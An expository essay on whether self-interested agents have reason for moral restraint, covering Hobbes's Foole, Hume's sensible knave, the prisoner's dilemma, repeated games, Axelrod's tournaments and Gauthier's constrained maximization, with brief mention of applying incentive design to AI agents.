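# Deriving Moral Restraint from Self-Interest, and Designing Incentives for AI Agents to Cooperate

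## The question and the game behind it

Moral restraint means forgoing an advantage because taking it would wrong others. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether a person who cares only about her own ends has any reason to practise it. Contractarians, whose tradition goes back to Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), answer that self-interested people would agree to moral rules because everyone fares better under them. In the twentieth century, defenders and critics of this argument began to state it in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory is now also applied to AI agents that learn from rewards or follow instructions to maximize a payoff. Several such agents together can leave one another worse off for the same reasons that people do. Anyone who wants them to cooperate can try changing the rules, payoffs or information they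 face.

### The Foole and the knave

Hobbes stated the philosophical problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), titled *Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition. His third law of nature is that people keep their covenants, and he defines injustice as breaking one. He then introduces a "Foole" who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The line paraphrases a psalm in which the fool denies God, as Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but asks why that should stop him. Since his preservation and contentment are his own business, it seems reasonable to him to keep or break covenants according to which benefits him, above all when breaking one would win him a kingdom and leave him with no reason to fear anyone's blame or power.

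Hobbes first answers that whether a choice is reasonable depends on what the chooser could foresee, so a betrayal that succeeds by luck was still a bad choice. He then argues that nobody survives without confederates where no government protects people. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, so a confederacy will take him in or keep him only by mistake, which he cannot count on. This is a strong argument against being a known covenant-breaker, but it is much weaker against a breach that nobody will discover, because his confederates would have no new reason to exclude him.

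David Hume took up that harder case a century later, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751; text from Hume Texts Online). His "sensible knave" agrees that society needs honesty as a general rule, but thinks a particular dishonest act may add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage. So he observes the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admits that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He replies that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputation for good. He adds that honest people feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit outweighs, and that they value peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. The knave may lack these feelings, and Hume concedes that a man whose heart does not rebel at villainy has lost a considerable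 motive to virtue.

### Whose ends, and how to measure them

The theory of rational choice gives a more exact account of self-interest. An agent has *preferences*, which rank the possible outcomes, and *utilities*, numbers that represent the ranking and the relative size of the steps in it. The philosopher David Gauthier, the best-known modern defender of Hobbes's project, compares utility with temperature in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), because in both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the intervals are meaningful once someone has chosen them. A utility of 2 is therefore not "twice as good" as a utility of 1, and two people who each have a utility of 2 may not be equally well off. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the action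 with the highest total.

Philosophers disagree about what these numbers measure. *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma* (Haji, 1989) distinguishes two views. On one, utility is the benefit or harm that an outcome does to the agent. On the other, which Gauthier holds, it measures how strongly she prefers the outcome, as long as the preference would survive reflection and experience. The second view allows for a preference that is the agent's own but not selfish, such as a woman's desire above all to build a hospital. The word "self-interest" hides this distinction. Hume had similarly observed that self-love needs some prior desire to make its objects enjoyable, and that benevolence can be that desire just as avarice can.

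Gauthier defines an "egoist" broadly, as anyone whose interests, whatever they are, have no necessary link with the interests of other people. He admits that this includes some people whose aims are directed at others. For example, two fundraisers for rival hospitals can have the same conflict as two thieves if neither gives any weight to what the other wants. *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier's main work, takes as a premise that the parties have no interest in one another's interests. Margaret Moore calls such agents "non-tuist" and quotes Gauthier's aim of generating morality "as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice".

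The premise doesn't have to be true of real people. It keeps sympathy out of the argument, so that a successful derivation would hold even for someone who has none, such as Hume's knave. A critic can still reject the premise. In 1903, G. E. Moore denied that anything could be good for one person only, and on a view like his, one person's reason to bring something about is a reason for everyone. Gauthier sets this objection aside. He observes that if it were correct, it would refute the standard theory of rational choice along with egoism, and he finds this refutation easy but unpersuasive.

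### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that goes with the game. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they each get a substantial sentence. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of a minor crime.

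Staying silent is *cooperating* with the other prisoner and confessing is *defecting*. With higher numbers for better outcomes, and the payoff to Row first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the payoff of 3 for exploiting a cooperator T (temptation), the 2 for mutual cooperation R (reward), the 1 for mutual defection P (punishment), and the 0 for being exploited S (sucker). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

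If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row by 1 whatever Column does, which makes it *strictly dominant*. Row does not have to predict Column's move or even know Column's payoffs. Column is in the same position, so two straightforward maximizers both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

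Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only her own. If one player switches to cooperation, her payoff drops from 1 to 0. In each of the other three cells, at least one player would gain by switching to defection. When both cooperate, either can raise her payoff from 2 to 3, and when only one cooperates, she can raise hers from 0 to 1.

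Gauthier concludes that egoism is self-defeating when egoists deal with one another and each one's result depends on the others' choices. An egoist who chooses in fixed surroundings, such as a buyer facing market prices she cannot influence, does well by maximizing her own benefit.

The ranking of the outcomes is enough to produce the dilemma, but its use in moral philosophy also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. In the table, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation always raises it by 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier put the game at the centre of his moral philosophy because each player gains at least as much from others' cooperation as she loses by her own.

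Haji says a situation is a real prisoner's dilemma only if neither player's choice influences the other's, the players have no further options (such as bribing the prosecutor), and the payoffs include everything they care about. The condition on payoffs shows how Hume's reply to the knave works. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator would lower Row's payoff by 1.5 through lost peace of mind. Row would then get 1.5 from exploiting a cooperator and 2 from cooperating with one, so defection would no longer dominate. Hume's reply therefore describes someone playing a different game and doesn't answer a knave for whom defection still dominates. A promise does not help by itself either. Haji imagines two robbers who swear before the robbery that neither will confess. Unless breaking the oath lowers their payoffs, each still does better by confessing.

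### Gauthier's thesis of 1967

If individual prudence leaves everyone at 1, perhaps morality would take them to 2. In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) developed this idea by proposing that morality might be a system of principles that is advantageous for everyone if everyone accepts and acts on it, but that requires some people to perform disadvantageous acts. He set out to show only that such a system is possible.

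In this thesis, a system is advantageous for everyone if each person does better under it than with no system at all, and also better than under a similar system that never required a disadvantageous act from anyone. An act is disadvantageous if the agent could have done something else that was better for her, counting all later effects. Telling the truth when nobody could ever detect the lie is disadvantageous in this sense, but repaying a loan to protect one's credit is not, because the money comes back in the end. For the thesis to hold, each person must gain more from the unrewarded honesty of others than she loses by her own.

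Gauthier's example is a disarmament pact between two hostile nations, A and B, whose preferences follow the order in the table above. If each can see what the other does, a prudent government keeps the pact. It foresees that rearming would raise its payoff from 2 to 3 only briefly, because the other nation would then rearm too and both would end at 1. If each can rearm in secret, the other cannot react, so each does better by violating the pact whether or not the other keeps it. Prudent nations will therefore disarm only where the other can see. Yet each may well lose more from the other's hidden weapons than it gains from its own. If so, both would do better under a pact that they kept even where violations would go unseen. Such a pact fits the thesis, but nations that are merely prudent cannot have its benefits.

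Advantage can explain why we should all be moral, because 2 each is better than 1 each. It can't explain why I should be moral as long as my conduct leaves yours unchanged, since I do better by defecting whether you are moral or not. The Foole therefore has a reason to want other people to keep their covenants, but not to keep his own. Gauthier concluded that a person who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one.

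*Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuhn, 2016) describes how Gauthier's use of the game changed. In 1967 he used it to model how morality can have two seemingly contradictory properties. By *Morals by Agreement*, he saw it as a special problem for the view that moral behaviour is individually rational. In that book he argued that a rational agent would acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who share that disposition.

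Even in 1967, Gauthier thought that the thesis captured too little of morality. Suppose A's scientists invent a missile defence that makes A invulnerable, and A can install it secretly. A now prefers that both sides break the pact. Gauthier calls a party "prudent but trustworthy" if it keeps only those agreements that still benefit it. Such a party will break this pact, but most people expect a moral person to keep some promises that have turned out badly for her. The thesis also leaves out fairness, because it requires that everybody gain but puts no condition on how they divide the gains.

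### Justifying, explaining and inducing cooperation

Discussions of the dilemma often conflate three tasks: justifying restraint to an egoist, explaining why cooperation arises, and bringing it about by design.

Justifying restraint to the Foole means giving him a reason that he must accept on his own terms. Haji warns against confusing a reason to agree to moral principles with a reason to comply with them. A contractarian might give certain principles a rational foundation by showing that rational people would all agree to them. The Foole could accept this and still ask whether complying with them is in his interest on every occasion.

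Cooperation may arise because the same players meet again and can punish or reward one another, or because cooperative types leave more offspring. These causes do not show what a player has reason to do in a game played only once. John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, saw this gap at once. Flood and Dresher's two players did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash replied that this did not make it irrational to defect in a single game.

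Designing for cooperation means changing the game. Hobbes wanted a coercive power that compels people to keep their covenants through terror of a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. In the table, a fine of 1.5 on every defection does this. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be under any fine above 1. Gauthier's nations have a gentler remedy. Each has an interest in letting the other detect its violations, because both will keep a pact that both can monitor.

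This does not address the Foole's question. Haji observes that once a sovereign enforces covenants, they no longer constrain anyone's self-interest, so "cooperation" is ordinary maximizing and Hobbes seems to have given up on reconciling duty with advantage where the two really conflict. Gauthier's *No Need for Morality* jokingly makes the same distinction. Adam Smith's Invisible Hand leads people to mutual benefit while they pursue their own gain, and where it fails, morality, the "Visible Foot", requires them to restrain that pursuit. A well-placed fine makes cooperation serve self-interest in more cases, so fewer cases require moral restraint.

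That is no objection for someone who has to get two nations to disarm, or two programs to share a resource. So there are two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether an agent who cares only about her own ends has reason not to wrong others, even when she could do so safely. The second is which changes to their incentives will make self-interested agents, including AI agents, cooperate, and how reliably.

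## When the game is repeated

Hobbes warned the Foole that a man who breaks his covenants will not find confederates afterwards. This warning only matters to someone who will need confederates again, and the players in a single prisoner's dilemma never meet again. Game theorists also study a repeated version, in which the same two players remember each other's past moves and, after each round, play another with probability *w*. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of future rounds "the shadow of the future" and thinks it can support cooperation even among egoists.

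### How likely another meeting must be

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. The *grim* strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Suppose Column plays grim. If Row always cooperates, she gets R in the first round, R in the second with probability *w*, R in the third with probability *w*², and so on. This adds up to R/(1 − *w*). If she defects at once, she gets T, and Column defects from then on. The best she can do afterwards is to defect as well, for P in each later round, so her total is T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

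R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. At *w* = 0.9, Row expects 20 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. Waiting a few rounds before she defects doesn't help, because she then faces the same comparison. So if both play grim and *w* is at least 1/2, neither gains by changing her strategy, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The threat is also credible, because once both have started to defect forever, each does best to continue.

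*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is more forgiving than grim, which gives Row a new way to exploit it. She can defect, cooperate while Column retaliates, and then defect again, earning T and S alternately for a total of (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good when *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is also 1/2 here. Permanent defection earns her the same against tit-for-tat as against grim, so the first condition still applies. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous move, so one of these three plans is always a best reply to it. Two players who both use it are therefore in equilibrium if *w* meets both conditions.

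Forgiveness is useful when people make mistakes, but tit-for-tat is not very forgiving. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 per round instead of 2. After the same mistake, two grim players would drop to 1 per round permanently.

Row is still a straightforward maximizer. She gives up 1 today because she expects that defecting would lose her more later, as a borrower repays a loan to protect his credit. Her cooperation is therefore not a disadvantageous act in the sense of Gauthier's 1967 thesis.

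### A known last round

If both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because nothing follows it. Their moves in round 99 therefore cannot affect what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would have had if both had cooperated throughout.

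People often don't play this way. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* (Skyrms 2022) reports that Flood and Dresher's two players both cooperated in 60 of their 100 rounds and both defected in only 14. In his comments on the experiment, Nash described the grim strategy and said it was an equilibrium if the players did not know when the game would stop, and "very nearly" one over a hundred rounds. With the payoffs in the table, the best reply to grim over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which yields 201 instead of the 200 from cooperating throughout.

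Skyrms describes three ways to sustain cooperation in a game of fixed length. The players may settle for a nearly optimal plan. They may be unable to reason through all the rounds, like a simple program that cannot count to 100. Or they may be unsure whether the other player is a rational egoist.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) illustrates this uncertainty with eight employers and nine workers, who are matched anonymously and at random in each period. Employers offer high or low wages, and well-paid workers can work hard or shirk. If everyone is known to be an egoist, wages stay low. But suppose each person has a 1/8 chance of being a "reciprocating robot", who pays well or works hard until he sees anyone do otherwise. Then, in one equilibrium, the egoists imitate the robots until the final period, when the egoistic workers shirk. A few people who really reciprocate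 can thus make cooperation profitable for everyone else. Cooperation still breaks down at the end here, but the other two ways of sustaining it can avoid that. Players who settle for almost the best plan may follow the grim strategy through all 100 rounds, and a program that cannot count to 100 cannot single out the last round for defection.

### The folk theorem

Grim and tit-for-tat are two of very many equilibria. In the early 1950s several game theorists independently found a general result, now called the *folk theorem*. It uses a player's *minimax* payoff, the lowest average payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can. In the table this is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response is to defect too. By the theorem, any pattern of play that gives each player more than her minimax payoff can be a Nash equilibrium, provided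 that the game has no known end, the players care enough about the future, and they can monitor one another. The players sustain the pattern by punishing anyone who departs from it.

Mutual cooperation satisfies this condition, but so do patterns that few people would call fair. If Row defects in every third round while Column always cooperates, Row averages about 2.33 and Column about 1.33. Column would get only 1 if the arrangement collapsed, so with a high enough *w* she has reason to accept it. Extortion strategies work by pushing an opponent into lopsided splits like this.

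Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of *w*, because if Column will defect no matter what Row does, Row only loses by cooperating. So the folk theorem shows that egoists can sustain cooperation, but not whether they will reach it or which form it will take.

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that fairness evolved to solve this selection problem. People have to settle on one equilibrium out of many, as drivers do with sides of the road, and they use shared ideas of fairness to choose. This explains why a society would need some norm of fairness, but it gives an egoist no reason to prefer a fair equilibrium to one that favours her.

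### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited social scientists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament had fourteen entries. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Every match lasted 200 moves, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose authors knew the results of the first. It also became the most common strategy when Axelrod simulated evolution by letting successful programs multiply. He thought it succeeded because it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it.

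Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won on total points by cooperating profitably with other cooperative programs, so its success depended on which programs entered and how Axelrod ranked them. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-analysed data from the first tournament along with newer data and found that the result depends on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the exact payoffs.

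The original result does hold up under its own rules. Owen Campbell, who helps maintain an open-source library of these strategies, got the surviving Fortran code for the second tournament running. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that tit-for-tat came first again, although the replication was not exact because one strategy did unexpectedly badly.

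The claims about evolution have held up less well. Binmore points out in his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* that tit-for-tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the surviving population. Axelrod tried six starting populations, and tit-for-tat was the most common survivor in five of them. Bruce Linster explored the possible starting mixtures systematically and found that tit-for-tat finished first only about a quarter of the time. When Linster started instead with all 26 of the simplest programs, the unforgiving grim strategy often ended up as more than half the population.

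In longer simulations run by Daniel Probst, even the rule of never defecting first did not last, and evolution eventually favoured what Binmore calls "mean machines". The simplest is *tat-for-tit*, which defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again. Two copies of it both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Against someone who always cooperates, it defects forever and gets a payoff of 3 every round. So evolution can produce agents who cooperate with their equals and exploit anyone who doesn't retaliate.

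### Reputation and who does the punishing

You might cooperate with me because I cooperated with you (*direct reciprocity*) or because of how I treated somebody else (*indirect reciprocity*). Binmore models indirect reciprocity with three players, two of whom meet in each period while the third watches. Occasionally a player dies and a newcomer replaces him. Everyone cooperates, and if a player cheats, her next partner defects against her, whoever that is. When a newcomer called Olive meets Adam while Eve watches, Adam treats Olive well even if he will never meet her again, because Eve would otherwise punish him.

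The earlier derivation still holds if everyone who learns of a betrayal defects against the cheat forever, except that *w* becomes the probability that the cheat will play again with somebody who knows about the betrayal. The threshold is still 1/2. Binmore gives the Antwerp diamond market as a real example. Traders there hand over stones for inspection without written contracts, because anyone under suspicion loses access to the market.

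But Eve may not want to punish Adam. If he is willing to cooperate with her in future, she could forgive him and get 2 per round instead of starting a feud. Confronting or reporting a cheat can also take time and lose her friends. If everyone reasons like this, the threat of punishment isn't credible. The usual solution is a convention that treats failure to punish as an offence, so that Eve risks her own standing by letting Adam off. The same rule applies to anyone who fails to punish Eve, and so on, so no further rules are needed.

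Herbert Gintis doubts that this works well enough, objecting that monitoring and punishment take a lot of effort. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), he also objects that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable when there are several players. Binmore replies that people in small communities watch their neighbours with almost no effort, and often enjoy it. Punishment can start with mild disapproval, and someone who treats an outsider as an insider risks becoming an outsider himself. Binmore also argues that Gintis's standard for stability is too strict, since no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could meet it.

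In a well-known experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, subjects chose how much to contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. After ten periods nearly all gave nothing. When they could pay a small sum to impose a larger loss on a free rider, they learned to cooperate, although a pure egoist would never pay to punish someone he will not meet again. Binmore answers that a slight anger at free riders is enough to produce this result. He may well be right, but that anger is a motive other than self-interest, so an argument meant to persuade someone without such feelings can't rely on it.

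### Morality as an equilibrium

Binmore believes that repeated play is the only sound basis that game theory offers for morality. He considers cooperation in a true one-shot dilemma irrational. *The Origins of Fair Play* argues this from the meaning of the payoffs, which economists assign by asking what a person would choose. Giving Row 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with one just means that she would defect if she knew that Column was going to cooperate. Her payoffs against a defector likewise mean that she would defect if she knew that Column was going to defect. Defection is therefore dominant by the definition of the game, and Binmore considers it futile to look for a way around this.

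If payoffs have this meaning, the argument is valid but applies narrowly, because a person who would cooperate with another cooperator is by definition not playing a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier disputes the prior assumption that a rational agent should choose act by act rather than commit herself to a way of choosing. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, finds no evidence that people have reliable inner commitments that others can detect. If they do, he asks, why do nearly all subjects end up defecting after about ten trials played for money?

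The two philosophers also disagree about what would count as success. Gauthier wrote that if duty were no more than interest, "morals would be superfluous". Binmore thinks people would still need moral rules to know which equilibrium to follow. He adds that the state cannot supply a firmer foundation, because police and judges are players too, and a law lasts only if they have an incentive to enforce it. Hobbes's sovereign therefore depends on the same kind of equilibrium as everyone else.

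Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, tries to keep Gauthier's aim while giving it this foundation. He objects that Gauthier never explains how rational agents internalize a disposition to restrain themselves. In his own account, repeated dealings produce conventions, which people follow because others do. The conventions reward those who conform, and they also spread information about how people tend to behave, so agents can tell whom to trust. Moral conduct is then rational within a society that already has suitable conventions. But an egoist who can profit from a breach that the conventions don't expose still has no reason to refrain.

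### Undetected wrongs, last meetings and powerless victims

The derivation can be extended to show how unlikely discovery must be for betrayal to benefit Row. Suppose a betrayal is discovered with probability *d*, and discovery ends all future cooperation. Row gains 1 now but, if discovered, loses 1 in every later round, or *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Betrayal therefore benefits her if *d* is below (1 − *w*)/*w*. At *w* = 0.9 this threshold is 1/9, so she should cooperate if the chance of discovery is 12% and betray if it is 10%.

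In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) argues that Binmore must assume very reliable monitoring among early humans, and that intuitions about justice would have given them no advantage if monitoring was that good. Binmore can point to villages and foraging bands where little stays hidden, but he also says that foragers secretly hoard food when they think they won't be caught. Better monitoring reduces the number of safe opportunities to cheat, but Hume's knave asks only why he should pass up the ones that remain.

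At a last meeting with no witnesses, *w* is zero and defection is the best choice. Defenders reply that such meetings are rare, because someone like Eve is usually watching and people seldom know which meeting will be the last. When they do know, many act as the theory predicts. In another experiment by Fehr and colleagues, workers could repay generous employers with extra effort. Binmore notes that in 16 of the 26 final rounds where workers had this chance, they put in the least effort possible. In the other ten, they gave something back when it could no longer benefit them, which the theory of repeated games gives an egoist no reason to do.

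The powerless victim is a harder case for the theory, because a longer future does not help her. If Column can neither defect nor leave, Row gets 3 per round by exploiting her and 2 by cooperating, whatever the value of *w*. Chiotis accepts that a contractarian has to explain why people with no concern for one another should not exploit those weaker than themselves, and he looks to social conventions for the answer. Bystanders could punish Row on Column's behalf. Binmore, however, holds that fairness balances power and cannot replace it, and he accepts that insiders often deny outsiders the consideration they show one another. By the folk theorem, a society that protects Column and one that lets its members exploit her can both be in equilibrium. A self-interested bystander has reason to prefer the society that protects her only if he benefits from that protection or might one day be in her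 position.

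## Gauthier's argument for a disposition to cooperate

Repeated play gives an egoist no reason for restraint at a last meeting without witnesses. Gauthier thinks she can have a reason even there, if the other person can tell how she is disposed to choose. The idea comes from Hobbes's warning to the Foole about confederates. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) quotes a passage in which Gauthier reads this warning as a claim about dispositions. If others know or suspect that a man decides case by case whether to keep his word, they will exclude him from arrangements that depend on trust, and may do so before he has broken any covenant.

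### The steps of the argument

The argument in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986) runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent maximizes her expected utility, whatever her ends are.
2. She can apply this standard to her way of choosing as well as to single acts. So she can ask which disposition, or settled tendency to choose in a certain way, would bring her the most utility.
3. Other people can partly detect her disposition.
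4. Those who are willing to cooperate do so with people they believe to be disposed to cooperate in return, and refuse everyone else.
5. If there are enough such people and they detect dispositions well enough, an agent who is disposed to cooperate does better than one who always takes the most profitable action. Her disposition is therefore rational.
6. An act that expresses a rational disposition is itself rational, even if another act would have paid her more.

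The last step raises the separate question of whether a useful disposition makes the act it leads to rational. The earlier steps are about what benefits the agent, and one can test them with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore would object at the outset, since he holds that the payoffs already record what a player would choose. The economist Robert Sugden rejects this kind of objection in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. He takes the payoffs to represent what a player would choose if the outcome depended on her alone. Row's payoffs of 3 and 2 then mean that she prefers the outcome in which she exploits Column to the one in which both cooperate. They don't determine what it is rational for her to do when Column is choosing too, so Gauthier doesn't contradict himself when he says that rational players can cooperate in the dilemma.

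Sugden quotes Gauthier as calling the choice of a disposition "a heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximize utility. Gauthier doesn't mean that people literally choose their dispositions. Comparing dispositions could therefore show that one is better for a person than another even if she can't change hers. But a Foole who accepted the argument would still need to learn how to change his disposition.

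### Two kinds of maximizer

A straightforward maximizer looks only at her own expected payoff, so she defects in any prisoner's dilemma that is played once.

A *joint strategy* assigns an action to each player. For example, "both cooperate" is a joint strategy for Row and Column. A *constrained maximizer* intentionally does her part in a joint strategy when two conditions hold. First, if everyone did their part, she would do at least as well as if everyone acted individually, and her share would be close to what she would get from a fair bargain, for which Gauthier has his own theory. Second, her expected payoff from doing her part, given how likely she thinks the others are to do theirs, is higher than her payoff if everyone acted individually. If either condition fails, she behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

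In the standard table, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. The split is even, so the first condition holds. Suppose Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *x*. Her expected payoff from cooperating is then 2*x*, which is more than 1 only if *x* is above 1/2. So a constrained maximizer cooperates when she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate, and otherwise she defects.

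This is why a constrained maximizer does not cooperate unconditionally. Someone who cooperates with everybody gets 0 from every straightforward maximizer he meets, while a constrained maximizer who recognizes a straightforward maximizer defects and gets 1. But a constrained maximizer does not exploit an unconditional cooperator. She expects him to cooperate, so she cooperates too and gets 2, although she could have gotten 3 by defecting.

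A constrained maximizer also differs from an egoist who cooperates because it benefits him. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, imagines a version of the dilemma in which both players announce their moves and may revise them until neither wants to change, after which a referee carries them out. Neither player can defect alone, because the other would see the announcement and switch to defection too. Straightforward maximizers would therefore cooperate, just as constrained maximizers would. In a repeated game of known length, both types might play tit-for-tat for a while. But in the last round, a constrained maximizer who believes her partner is one too still cooperates, giving up a guaranteed gain of 1 that nobody could punish her for taking.

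### If everyone could see everyone's disposition

Gauthier first supposes that agents are transparent, meaning that each knows the others' dispositions for certain. He considers two arguments about which disposition would then serve an agent better, and HajiAliAkbari (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, agrees with him that only the second works.

The first argument favours straightforward maximization. Suppose an agent expects half of the people she meets to cooperate. A straightforward maximizer would get 3 by exploiting each cooperator and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 2. A constrained maximizer would get 2 from each cooperator and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.5. Straightforward maximization does better whenever the expected proportion of cooperators is above zero, because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with her.

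This calculation is flawed because it assumes that other people would treat her the same way whatever her disposition. If constrained maximizers can see that she is a straightforward maximizer, they will not cooperate with her. Gauthier's second argument takes this into account. As a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 from everyone. As a constrained maximizer, she gets 2 from the half who are also constrained and 1 from the rest, so her average is still 1.5, which is now the higher payoff.

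Once a constrained maximizer is in a game with a cooperative partner, she does worse than she could by defecting. As McClennen puts it, her advantage lies in her opportunities rather than her choices, because she can enter mutually beneficial arrangements that are closed to a straightforward maximizer.

### How good detection must be

Real people are not transparent. According to Uzan-Milofsky, the philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that an earlier version of the argument tacitly assumed they were, and Gauthier introduced *translucency* in response. Other people can detect a translucent agent's disposition better than by chance, but not with certainty.

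To find out how much better than chance they must be, Gauthier rescales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited 0. Mutual defection is worth u′ and mutual cooperation u″, with u″ the larger. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will be taken in and exploited.
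- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone gets u′ from an encounter in which nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer meets another one with probability *r*, and if they recognize each other she gains u″ − u′. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and if he takes her in she loses u′. Her expected utility is therefore

u′ + *rp*(u″ − u′) − (1 − *r*)*q*u′.

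A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting constrained ones. He meets one with probability *r*, takes her in with probability *q*, and then gets 1 instead of u′:

u′ + *rq*(1 − u′).

Constrained maximization pays better when the first sum is larger than the second, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/[*r*(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating with her. It is always more than 1 because the first gain is larger, so detection has to be better than chance even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer. The second term represents the risk of being exploited, which grows as straightforward maximizers become more common.

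Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 gives u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, and the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must be above | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 9% |
| 1/4 | 5 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 33% |
| 9/10 | 2.1 | 47% |

When half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer who always recognizes others like her still does better than a straightforward maximizer if she misjudges fewer than one straightforward maximizer in three. When only a tenth is constrained, she must misjudge fewer than about one in eleven. She can make more mistakes if cooperation is more rewarding. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 2.5 instead of 2, *p*/*q* would only have to be above 2 in an evenly divided population.

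Gauthier's calculation leaves out one kind of mistake, in which two constrained maximizers meet and only one trusts the other. The one who trusts gets 0 and her partner gets 3. With the standard payoffs this hardly matters, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each constrained maximizer trusts another with probability *a*, her average payoff from such meetings is 1 − *a* + 2*a*, or 1 + *a*. The condition then has the same form as before, with *a* in place of *p*. To meet it, she must trust constrained maximizers at least two or three times as often as she trusts straightforward ones, and more often still if constrained maximizers are rare.

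The condition also implies that a population with too few constrained maximizers can stay that way. As *r* approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit, so a lone constrained maximizer never benefits from her disposition. If *p*/*q* is 5, constrained maximization benefits those who practise it when more than a quarter of the population does, and leaves them worse off when fewer do. Gauthier accepts this in a passage that Sugden quotes, saying that constrained maximization would not be beneficial "in a world of Fooles", but that anyone in the company of reasonably just people has reason to be just too. He thinks a population of constrained maximizers would be rationally stable, and compares it with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim that a population of reciprocal altruists would be genetically stable. Even if he is right, that stability does not give a Foole among Fooles any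 reason to change.

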